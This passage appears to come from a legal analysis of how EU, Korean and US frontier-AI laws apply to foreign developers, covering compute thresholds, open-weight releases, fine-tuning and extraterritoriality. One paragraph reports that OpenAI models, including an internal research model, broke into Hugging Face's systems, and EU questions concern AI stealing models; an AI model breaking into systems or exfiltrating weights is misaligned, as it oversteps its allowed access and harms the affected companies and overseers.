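The regulator could solve the developer's problem by publishing the figure at the start of each period and applying it to every run that begins before the next one. It would then need reliable reports from every company that might have the largest run, including foreign companies and those that keep their best models for internal use. Publishing the figure would also reveal a trade secret, since anyone could multiply it by ten to find the size of the largest run. Rounding the figure would make that calculation less precise.

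A threshold based on the largest run to date can rise but never fall. It would automatically exempt the bookkeeping models once the largest runs had grown enough, but it would also leave the cyberattack model further below the threshold each time a run set a new record. Kumar and Manning base the choice on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from its position relative to the frontier.

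## When European and Korean law covers a developer abroad

A developer in Beijing or San Francisco can have duties under the EU AI Act without an office, a server or an employee in Europe. Under *Article 2*, the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers foreign providers and professional users of an AI system (a product, such as a chatbot, that contains a model) "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

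The rule about placing on the market is fairly clear because it uses concepts that the EU has long applied to other products. The rule about output is much harder to apply. According to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the London law firm Slaughter and May, legislators wanted to stop companies from sending data out of the EU, processing it with AI abroad and bringing the results back. But the wording is much broader. If someone makes a picture with an AI system in India and shares it on social media in the EU, the Act could cover the system's provider.

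The European Commission narrowed the output rule a little in its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, where it wrote that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in the EU should not be enough by itself to trigger the rule. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that providers still don't know how to prove that a use was unauthorised, since other guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough. The firm thinks some providers may delay features in Europe or withhold them.

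This dispute matters more for chatbots and other systems than for models. If someone in Shanghai writes an article with a Chinese chatbot and a reader in Madrid sees it, the chatbot's provider might have duties for the system. A developer's duties for the underlying model depend on a clearer rule, which is whether the model has been put on the EU market. The article does not put it there.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

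A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A model is placed on the EU market when it is first supplied there "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services is probably acting commercially, while a university that posts a model purely for research has a better argument that it is not.

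The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list nine examples of placing a model on the market. A developer can do so through a software library, a programming interface, a public download site, a cloud service or a physical copy, or by copying the model onto a customer's own computers. Building the model into a web chatbot or a mobile app that people in the EU can use also counts.

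The ninth example covers some models used only inside the company. A developer places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If a company in Singapore kept a model private but used it to decide loan applications from people in France, the Commission would treat that model as being on the EU market.

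A model used only for research is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) uses the incident to ask whether the Act applies to models that companies use only internally, and warns companies not to assume that it doesn't. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer whose model is used for nothing else can argue that it falls outside the definition. That argument is weaker if the model also helps run a service the developer sells in Europe.

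Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats the large pre-training run and the developer's later training as stages of one model. If Alibaba made Qwen3-235B available in the EU when it first released the model in April 2025, it probably has until the 2027 deadline, even for versions it has trained further since. By the same reasoning, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, would count as one model.

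### The EU representative and the open-source exemption

Under Article 54 of the Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. This gives the Commission someone in the EU to deal with. Slaughter and May note that the representative must do more than pass on correspondence, so appointing one adds costs and potential liability.

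Providers of many open-source models don't need a representative. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider can't charge for any of this, but it can sell optional services alongside the model. The European Commission would reject a licence limited to research, for example, or one that requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. It accepts terms that require users to credit the developer or that place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

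Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If GLM-5.2 meets the other conditions and is not a model with systemic risk, Z.ai doesn't need an EU representative or have to prepare technical documentation for the Commission or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and a public summary of the model's training data.

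The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so whether a developer qualifies can depend on an uncertain compute figure. An open-source developer that used 9 × 10^24 operations normally needs no representative, but a developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 must appoint one before release unless it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The exemption also removes the duty to keep the technical documents that would help the Commission check the figure.

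### A Chinese open-weight model in Europe

Suppose a company in Shanghai trains Model Y, a general-purpose model with 50 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives 6 × 10^24 operations, which is between the EU's lower and upper thresholds.

Suppose the developer uploads Model Y's weights to a public website that another company runs, and people in the EU download them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer is the provider. The company that runs the website is not, and neither are people who only download and use the model. The guidelines don't discuss whether a website open to the whole world is aimed at the EU market, so the developer could argue that it isn't. That argument would be hard to win if the developer had done nothing to discourage European users.

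A cloud company in Germany then offers Model Y to its customers. The Shanghai developer remains the provider, because the model was already available in the EU and only the first supply counts as placing it on the market. The developer would also be the provider if it had supplied Model Y to the German company before anyone else in the EU. EU product rules often give duties to importers and distributors too, but the law firm Freshfields points out that the AI Act applies those roles only to AI systems, so the German company has no duties as a distributor of the model. If it builds a chatbot around Model Y and sells it, it may have separate duties as the chatbot's provider.

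Now suppose the developer releases Model Y only outside the EU, under a licence that forbids its use or distribution in Europe. A Brazilian company ignores the licence, builds Model Y into an accounting program and sells the program in Spain. The European Commission would normally treat the Shanghai developer as the provider of a model that reached Europe in this way. But if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's use in products meant for Europe, the Brazilian company becomes the provider instead.

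The Brazilian company would then have to describe the training of a model it did not train, and it might face a claim for breaking the licence. These risks give other companies a strong reason to respect the exclusion. They do not help the Commission much if someone in Spain downloads the weights for private use, because that person has placed nothing on the market.

The guidelines don't specify what makes an exclusion clear enough. A prominent clause in the licence and a block on downloads from EU addresses would probably work. A clause alone is riskier if the developer leaves the weights on a site that serves European users, because a public download is one of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. The developer could also lose the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes Europeans does not let "anyone" access the model. If the exclusion then failed, the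 developer would probably have to appoint a representative and prepare the technical documentation.

### When fine-tuning makes a company the provider

An EU company that fine-tunes Model Y may become the provider of the new version. Such fine-tuning is common, because developers worldwide build on Chinese models. The National Law Review reports that about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

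The European Commission considers a downstream modifier a provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Model Y, a third is 2 × 10^24 operations. With ordinary training, the EU company would need about 6.7 trillion tokens to reach that. Fine-tuning Model Y on one billion tokens of legal documents would use 3 × 10^20 operations, or 0.005 percent of the original compute, so the Shanghai developer would remain the only provider.

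The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number of operations would cover minor changes to a very large model and miss major changes to a small one. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the one-third threshold today, but expects more to reach it in the future.

An indicator of one third may be too high for reasoning training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. A European company that improved someone else's model this way would stay under the indicator. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, since the test is whether the model changed significantly, but it would have to argue that the change was significant without relying on the compute indicator.

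If the company does become a provider, its duties normally cover only its own changes. It must document the modification, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for models with systemic risk.

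Sometimes it is also unclear who modified the model. A customer may upload data to the Shanghai developer's website and have the developer's computers fine-tune the model on it. The European Commission considers control over the weights an important factor, so the developer may be responsible for the modification if it keeps the new weights to itself.

### When the original compute is unknown

Developers often don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure for the original model and can't estimate it, the European Commission lets the modifier use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of the original model's compute. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not.

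Suppose that the EU company fine-tunes Model Y on 200 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^22 operations. If the Shanghai developer has published its training compute, the company can see that it added only 1 percent and is not a provider. If the developer has published nothing about its data and the company cannot estimate the compute, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 applies, and the same fine-tuning makes the company a provider.

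The substitute is a default for missing facts, used only while the original model's training compute is unknown. It usually makes coverage more likely because it sets a lower threshold than the ordinary test. A model presumed to have systemic risk was trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a third of its real compute is more than a third of 10^25. The same reasoning applies to ordinary general-purpose models above 10^23. The substitute is more lenient only when the original model is in its category despite being below that category's compute threshold, for example because the Commission designated it. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two real models and assumes that DeepSeek V3.2 does not have systemic risk.

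| Original model | Original compute | A third of the original | Substitute if the compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Y (invented) | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Invented model that the Commission has designated | 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The difference is largest for Model Y, where the substitute is 60 times lower than the real threshold. This gives a modifier good reason to estimate the original compute, and even a poor estimate would be informative. If Model Y had used ten times less compute than the EU company thought, a third of the true figure would be 2 × 10^23, still more than three times what the company used. But the Commission generally expects estimates to be accurate within 30 percent, so it is unclear whether such a rough estimate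 would be enough to avoid the substitute.

The modifier bears the consequences of a fact that the original developer kept secret. This is tolerable for ordinary models, because the modifier's duties cover only its own changes, but it is harsher for a model with systemic risk.

### The first information requests

The European Commission could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Before then, its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission still describes these talks as its first choice for assessing compliance.

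Mätzler, whose firm acts as the EU representative for model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, both reported the requests on 26 August. Euractiv wrote that the Commission had acted that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the following weekend.

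More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv reported that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

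In an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had sent binding requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies she did not name. It would be useful to know which questions the Chinese companies received, because Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. A Chinese company that received those questions would know that the Commission had probably placed its model in the upper tier.

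### What the Commission can do to an absent provider

According to Euractiv, if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another and fine the developer for not answering that one. According to the briefing on Mondaq, failing to answer a single request is enough for a fine. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million.

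The Commission can most easily collect a fine from a company with money or property in Europe. A Chinese developer that gives away its weights and has no European customers could decide not to pay, and the Commission would probably need help from a Chinese court or the Chinese government to make it pay. A developer that sells access to its model in Europe has more to lose, because the Commission can require it to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, can restrict the model or recall it from the EU market.

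A restriction works well on a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can cut off European customers. The Commission can order the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing it, but copies already downloaded will keep working. The German cloud company in the earlier example could keep hosting Model Y, and the Commission could not fine the company for the developer's failures because it is not the model's provider. If the company had used Model Y in its own product, however, it could complain to the AI Office about the developer. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can lead the office to open an inquiry.

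The Commission can also examine an open-weight model without help from its developer, as the US testing body CAISI did with GLM-5.2. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the Commission's Joint Research Centre was testing Chinese models on its own secure computers and had not asked the developers for access or licences. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a couple more. A Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the Joint Research Centre's study, so these tests are not a full safety assessment. Testing will also not reveal how much compute the developer used or what data it copied.

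Staffing limits how many providers outside the EU the AI Office can pursue. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Copyright standards for training abroad

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source developers below 10^25, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Copyright is one of the few subjects on which the EU places duties on all of these providers. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer) unless the owner has opted out. The policy must explain how the developer will find and respect these opt-outs.

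Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, extends this duty to training outside the EU. Its stated aim is that no developer should gain an advantage in the European market by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. Suppose the developer of Model Y copied articles from a French newspaper that had opted out, but did all the copying in a country where this was legal. Under the recital, the developer's policy should still have respected the opt-out.

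The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais rejects this result in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*. Recitals can help to interpret an article but cannot create new duties, and Quintais argues that this recital adds a territorial rule that Article 53 does not contain. Quintais also relies on the principle that copyright is territorial, which means that the law of the place where someone copies a work decides whether the copying is legal. If all the copying happened outside the EU, the model can enter the European market without infringing EU copyright, because selling or sharing it involves no further mining.

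Supporters of recital 106 answer that the recital sets a condition for entering the EU market. Abbamonte derives this condition from Article 2, which covers every provider that places a model on that market, wherever the provider is based. Stieper and Denger make a similar argument. On this view, the EU is requiring products in its market to meet its standards, as it does when it regulates product safety, and is not claiming that copying abroad was illegal.

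Other scholars look for a link between the copying and Europe. Peukert would apply the duty if the developer had copied from websites on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary copyright law already covers that case. Rosati argues that copying is an essential part of making a model, so offering the model in Europe can connect the whole process to EU law. Quintais replies that EU law treats mining data and supplying a finished model as separate acts.

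The market-entry argument answers the objection about territory well, because a condition of sale can apply even when nobody has infringed copyright. It is weaker against the objection about the legal status of recitals. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with "Union copyright law", and if that law does not apply to copying abroad, a developer can ignore the French opt-out when copying there and still comply with the article. A court that agreed with the argument's supporters would have to read the recital's wider standard into the article.

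Quintais prefers a voluntary solution, in which developers sign a code of practice and promise to follow EU copyright standards wherever they train their models. This avoids the legal difficulty but doesn't bind developers that don't sign. The dispute could start to affect those developers in practice, now that the Commission has sent copyright questions to companies outside Europe.

### How Korea's approach differs

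South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Coverage therefore depends less on who first supplied a model locally than it does under the EU's model rules. If Model Y's licence forbade use in Korea and Korean companies used the model anyway, the licence alone would not exempt the developer, because that use might still affect the Korean market. The developer could argue that it should not be responsible under the Act for effects it had tried to prevent. The European dispute about output is similar, because a provider there also has to show that it did not authorise a use.

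Korea also requires some foreign AI businesses to appoint a domestic representative. As in the EU, this helps the regulator once a company accepts that the law covers it, but much less when coverage is unclear, because a company that believes the law doesn't cover it has no reason to appoint anyone.

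## When American law covers a developer abroad

The EU and Korea included explicit rules for foreign developers in their AI laws. American legislators have mostly left the matter to the courts, so whether a law covers a foreign developer depends on a few words in its coverage clause and on older case law about how far federal and state statutes reach.

Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen trains a general-purpose model, Model Z, with 3 × 10^26 operations, well above the American threshold. The laboratory offers the weights free on a public website. It has no office, employees or paying customers in the United States, but thousands of Americans download the model.

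| Law or bill | Territorial link | Is the laboratory covered? | Its best argument against coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None in the definitions | Yes, on a literal reading | Courts presume that California statutes stop at the state border |
| New York RAISE Act | Model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York | Probably | It deployed the model only in China |
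| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" | Probably | It does no business with Americans |
| 2024 Senate bill | Model "accessible to users in the United States" | Yes | None on these facts |

### What the clauses leave open

The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack does not require the "person" who trains a frontier model, or the deployment of one, to have any connection to California. Read literally, the law covered the laboratory from the day it started training, and would have covered it even if it had never released Model Z outside China.

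The legislature probably didn't mean that, and California courts can avoid that reading because they presume that a state statute does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature showed that it should. In Sullivan v. Oracle (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime rules to visiting employees for days they worked in California, but refused to apply California's unfair competition law to their work in other states. A court that treated SB 53 the same way would look for a connection to California, such as downloads there. The duty to publish a report when releasing a model would then be easier to apply to the laboratory than any duty that starts with training.

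A developer that is covered may also face few consequences. According to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to large frontier developers. A laboratory with revenue below $500 million would have the basic duties but would not face those penalties.

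New York could argue from the word "operating" that its law covers the laboratory, wherever the laboratory deployed Model Z. If a student in Buffalo runs the downloaded model on a home computer, the model is operating partly in New York. The laboratory could reply that the legislature meant operation by the developer, because otherwise a single download by a stranger could bring any developer under the law.

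Three definitions in the FRONTIER Act refer to interstate or foreign commerce. A model must be "made available or used" in such commerce, the developer must operate in it, and deploying a model means making the model available in it. In American constitutional law, foreign commerce means commerce between the United States and other countries, so a laboratory that dealt only with customers in Asia would have a good argument that the bill does not cover it.

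Model Z meets the first condition once American businesses use it. The second is less certain because the laboratory sells nothing to Americans. But the definition of "deploy" requires no payment, and federal courts usually read "commerce" broadly, so a free public release would probably be enough. The result could be different if the laboratory had released Model Z only in China and an American company had obtained a copy against the laboratory's wishes, because the laboratory might not be operating in American commerce even though its model was being used there.

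The 2024 Senate bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), has the clearest wording for an open-weight model. Its test is whether Americans can get the model, and it expressly treats an open-source release as deployment. The test would be harder to apply if the developer blocked downloads from American addresses, because people can disguise their location and the word "accessible" does not distinguish access that a developer offers from access that it tries to prevent.

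The Senate bill also had a timing problem. A developer would have had to evaluate a covered model before deploying it, but the bill covered a model only if it was accessible to Americans, and an unreleased model usually isn't. A court would probably have included models that a developer planned to release in the United States, even though the definition didn't mention planned releases. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

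### The FRONTIER Act's status and drafting errors

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text had not been released ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. If the bill has not passed by the time the old Congress ends, it will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it.

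Trahan's office posted a U.S. House draft of the original bill dated 22 July, the day before its introduction. The draft contains several errors that would matter if enacted.

The draft's most obvious error is in the compute threshold, which is printed as "10✖26". Read literally, that is 260 operations, which almost any model would exceed. Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the figure as 10²⁶ in its summary, and American courts can correct an obvious clerical mistake, so the error would be unlikely to change anyone's duties.

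The cross-references are also wrong but easy to repair. The draft numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other clauses cite them by letter. For example, the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute figure "in subsection (l)", which does not exist. L is the twelfth letter, and the twelfth definition defines a frontier model. The other letters match in the same way, which suggests that someone renumbered the list without updating the references.

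The draft's definition of an affiliate could cause a dispute. Affiliates' revenue and spending count towards the bill's size tiers, but the draft defines an affiliate only as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". SB 53 includes both direct and indirect control. If a huge Chinese internet company owned the Shenzhen laboratory directly, it would not be an affiliate under the draft's literal wording, and its revenue and spending would not count. They would count if it owned the laboratory through a holding company. Congress surely didn't intend this difference, but the literal wording produces a workable rule, so a judge would have less reason to treat it as a clerical mistake, and the laboratory might well win.

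The draft FRONTIER Act also omits useful words from California's definition. SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount. A developer that has used 4 × 10^25 of a planned 3 × 10^26 operations is clearly covered in California, but under the federal bill it could argue that it has not begun training a frontier model because no such model exists yet.

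### The presumption against extraterritoriality

Even if the laboratory fits the definition of a frontier developer, a court has to decide whether Congress meant to regulate what the laboratory did in China. American courts presume that Congress means its laws to apply only within the United States. The presumption is a rule for reading statutes, so a developer can benefit from it without presenting evidence.

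The modern version comes from Morrison v. National Australia Bank (2010). Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued it under American securities law, alleging that it had misrepresented the value of a business in Florida. The Supreme Court held that the law concerned share purchases and sales in the United States, so the alleged deception in Florida was not enough for the law to apply.

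RJR Nabisco v. European Community (2016), a case about an alleged international money-laundering scheme, set out the method in two steps:

1. The court asks whether the statute clearly shows that it applies abroad. If it does, the statute applies to foreign conduct within whatever limits Congress set.
2. If it does not, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If so, the statute applies even if other conduct took place abroad.

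Abitron v. Hetronic (2023) made the second step stricter. An Oklahoma company won about $96 million from foreign businesses that had used its trademarks, mostly on products sold in Europe. The Supreme Court set the award aside. The majority held that the test was whether the defendants had used the trademarks in American commerce, while four justices would have asked whether the products had confused customers in the United States. Under the majority's test, harmful effects in the United States are not enough if the relevant conduct happened elsewhere.

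The FRONTIER Act's general phrase about commerce would probably fail the first step. The securities statute in Morrison also mentioned foreign commerce, and the Court held that such a general reference did not overcome the presumption. The government could point out that the bill requires large developers to list each office they maintain "in the United States", which suggests that Congress expected some to have their headquarters elsewhere. But a bill that covers foreign companies could still apply only to what they do in the United States.

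Congress could settle the question with clearer wording. Soon after Morrison, it gave courts jurisdiction over securities cases brought by the government when foreign conduct has a "foreseeable substantial effect" in the United States. A similar clause in an AI law would make the laboratory's location much less important.

### Duties on training, release and incidents

Without such a clause, a court has to apply the second step to each duty separately, so the laboratory could have some of a frontier developer's duties but not others.

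The bill forbids a large frontier developer to develop a frontier model without first registering. This restricts training, which the laboratory did in Shenzhen, so the duty to register probably doesn't apply, even if Americans later download the model. The government would have a better case if the laboratory had rented chips in a Texas data centre and controlled them from China.

The duty on release is more likely to apply. It requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model. The laboratory would argue that it deployed Model Z in Shenzhen, by pressing a button there. The government would answer that deploying a model means making it available to someone else, and that the laboratory made Model Z available to people in the United States. Supplying the model to those people is part of the conduct the law regulates, so the case differs from one based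 only on harmful effects. The government's position would be stronger if the website stored the weights on American servers, and stronger still if the laboratory sold Americans access to the model.

Incident reporting is the hardest of the three. A developer must report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Suppose criminals use Model Z in a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage to hospitals in Ohio, and the laboratory learns of it but reports nothing. The attack happened in the United States, but the duty regulates the laboratory's failure to report, and it is unclear where that failure took place. The government could argue that it took place in Washington, where the report was due. That argument would let any federal filing requirement apply worldwide, which would leave little of the presumption.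 A narrower argument is that releasing a model in the United States creates a duty to report what the model does there. This would cover the Ohio attack but not a loss of control during an internal test in Shenzhen.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a model's development, release or internal use when it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order to stop developing Model Z in Shenzhen would face the same objection as the duty on training. But an order also binds anyone who knows of it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer, so it might stop an American website distributing the weights for the laboratory. It would be much harder to apply the order to a hospital or software company that had downloaded its own copy and was using it independently.

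### How far a state can reach

States face constitutional limits that Congress does not. The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign countries. Courts have long inferred from it that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case, National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), makes it harder to challenge state AI laws. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule and said the main concern was discrimination against outsiders. The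 Court kept a separate test, which strikes down a law if its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The producers lost under that test too, though the justices disagreed about how to use it.

SB 53 treats Californian and foreign developers alike, so a claim of discrimination would be weak. A developer could still argue that its compliance costs outweigh the benefits to Californians, but that would be hard to prove for duties to publish and report.

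SB 53 is weaker than the pork law in one respect. The pork law applied only to meat sold in California, while SB 53's definitions require no sale, download or other event there. In Ross, the Court distinguished an older case about an Illinois law that could block share sales between people with no connection to Illinois. A laboratory that kept its model entirely within China could similarly object that it has no connection to California. A court would probably respond by limiting SB 53 to developers with some link to California, which would preserve the statute but leave the minimum link uncertain. New York's law is safer because its text already requires a link to the state.

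The Shenzhen laboratory could also argue from the foreign-commerce part of the doctrine. In Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because it could prevent the United States from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade. Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board (1994) weakened that argument. The Court upheld a Californian tax method despite complaints from foreign governments, because Congress had known about such methods and had not banned them. California could point out that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote is only modest evidence that Congress accepts state regulation of foreign developers, because it involved one chamber and came before SB 53 became law.

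A conflict with American diplomacy would be a greater legal risk for California. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that made insurers disclose policies they or related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the law interfered with presidential agreements on compensating Holocaust victims. SB 53 also requires disclosure about conduct that may have happened abroad. If the United States and China agreed on how their laboratories should report accidents, the Shenzhen laboratory could argue that SB 53 interfered with the agreement.

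A California court would also need authority over the laboratory. That generally requires the laboratory to have directed relevant activity at California, and a free upload to the whole world is weak evidence that it did. A federal court hearing a claim under federal law can sometimes count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country, so the FRONTIER Act would be easier to enforce against the laboratory than California law.

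### Federal action against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) lists the suggested grounds, including unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the task force can use any other legal basis. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

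The order names only Colorado's law, which concerned discrimination by AI systems. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among other possible targets. Two members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to include the RAISE Act in its list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The department missed its 11 March deadline for the list and still had not published it when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

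In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and Jenner & Block found that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The department later supported xAI's free-speech challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create nude images of people, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. Neither case tested how far a state can regulate developers outside its borders.

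Political pressure has affected frontier laws more than litigation has. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

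An executive order can direct federal lawyers and sometimes attach conditions to federal money, but it cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued this since the order appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 therefore remains in force, and a foreign developer cannot use the order as a defence.

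### One federal rule or many state rules

The dispute over state AI laws is mostly about American companies, but its outcome will also determine which rules a foreign laboratory faces. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 debate that included Doug Fiefia, the legislator who wrote the failed Utah bill. Fiefia argued that states had acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments give Congress examples to build on. He opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", but accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

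Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, argued for one national standard, warning that states could define AI products differently and that small companies might leave states where complying became too difficult. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

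The three state frontier laws differ much more in the connection to the state they require than in how they define a model, so the complaint about conflicting definitions is weak in their case. A foreign laboratory therefore has a better reason than an American one to want a single rule.

The original FRONTIER Act could block state rules for such a laboratory without imposing federal ones. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. For this purpose, a developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, and no compute threshold or link to American commerce is required. The ban would therefore cover developers that have no federal duties. If the presumption against extraterritoriality kept the federal incident-reporting duty from applying to the Shenzhen laboratory, section 9 could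 still prevent California from requiring a report.

The word "new" makes even this uncertain. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they existed before the federal law. Trahan's office said the section was aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but a court might give more weight to the statute's text than to a sponsor's summary.

Trahan's revised outline would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. That would probably close the gap if courts compared the state and federal duties of each developer, because any state duty protects the public more than no federal duty. If courts compared the statutes as a whole, a state law with weaker rules for most developers could be overridden even if it were the only law that applied to a foreign laboratory.

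## Export rules that depend on where a model was made

The laws discussed so far cover a developer because its model reaches people in a particular market. Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so they depend on where a model, or the chips used to train it, came from. A laboratory in Shenzhen may need the Chinese government's permission to release a model abroad, even if no law in the destination country covers the model.

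### The tests in China's draft catalogue

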